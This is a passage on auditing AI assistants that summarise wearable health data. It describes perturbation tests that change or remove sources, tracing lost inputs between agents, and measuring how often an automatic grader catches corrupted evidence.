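An assistant that doesn't calculate weights won't match these figures exactly, but its answer should move in the right direction by roughly the right amount. If the band's reading changes to 7.8 hours and the answer stays at six, the assistant isn't using the new reading. If the answer becomes 7.8, the assistant is probably copying the band and ignoring the studies.

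Removing a source can mislead an auditor when another source agrees with it, because the estimate should stay about the same while the uncertainty grows. It is therefore better to change values as well. The method also works for behaviour. If the auditor deletes the gambler's £20 deposit limit from his log, the assistant should stop saying that he once acted on his wish to stop, but should still report what he wrote in his diary.

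In systems with several agents, the auditor also needs to see where a source was lost. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes a design that records each task and the earlier results it passes to later agents. If the band's reading reaches the data agent but not the agent that writes the answer, the fault is in the handover.

Narayanswamy and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared SensorFM's predictions with people's real results, but they relied on clinicians' ratings of the summaries. A more revealing test would include only the people whose results SensorFM predicted wrongly and check whether the summaries changed once Gemini had the correct information.

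An automatic grader needs testing too. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes testing one by corrupting the information behind an answer and checking whether the grader's score falls. The detection rate is the share of corrupted cases in which the score falls. If a grader gives lower scores in 70 of 100 such cases, it has missed the other 30, and it could also give a good score to an assistant that ignored the wristband.
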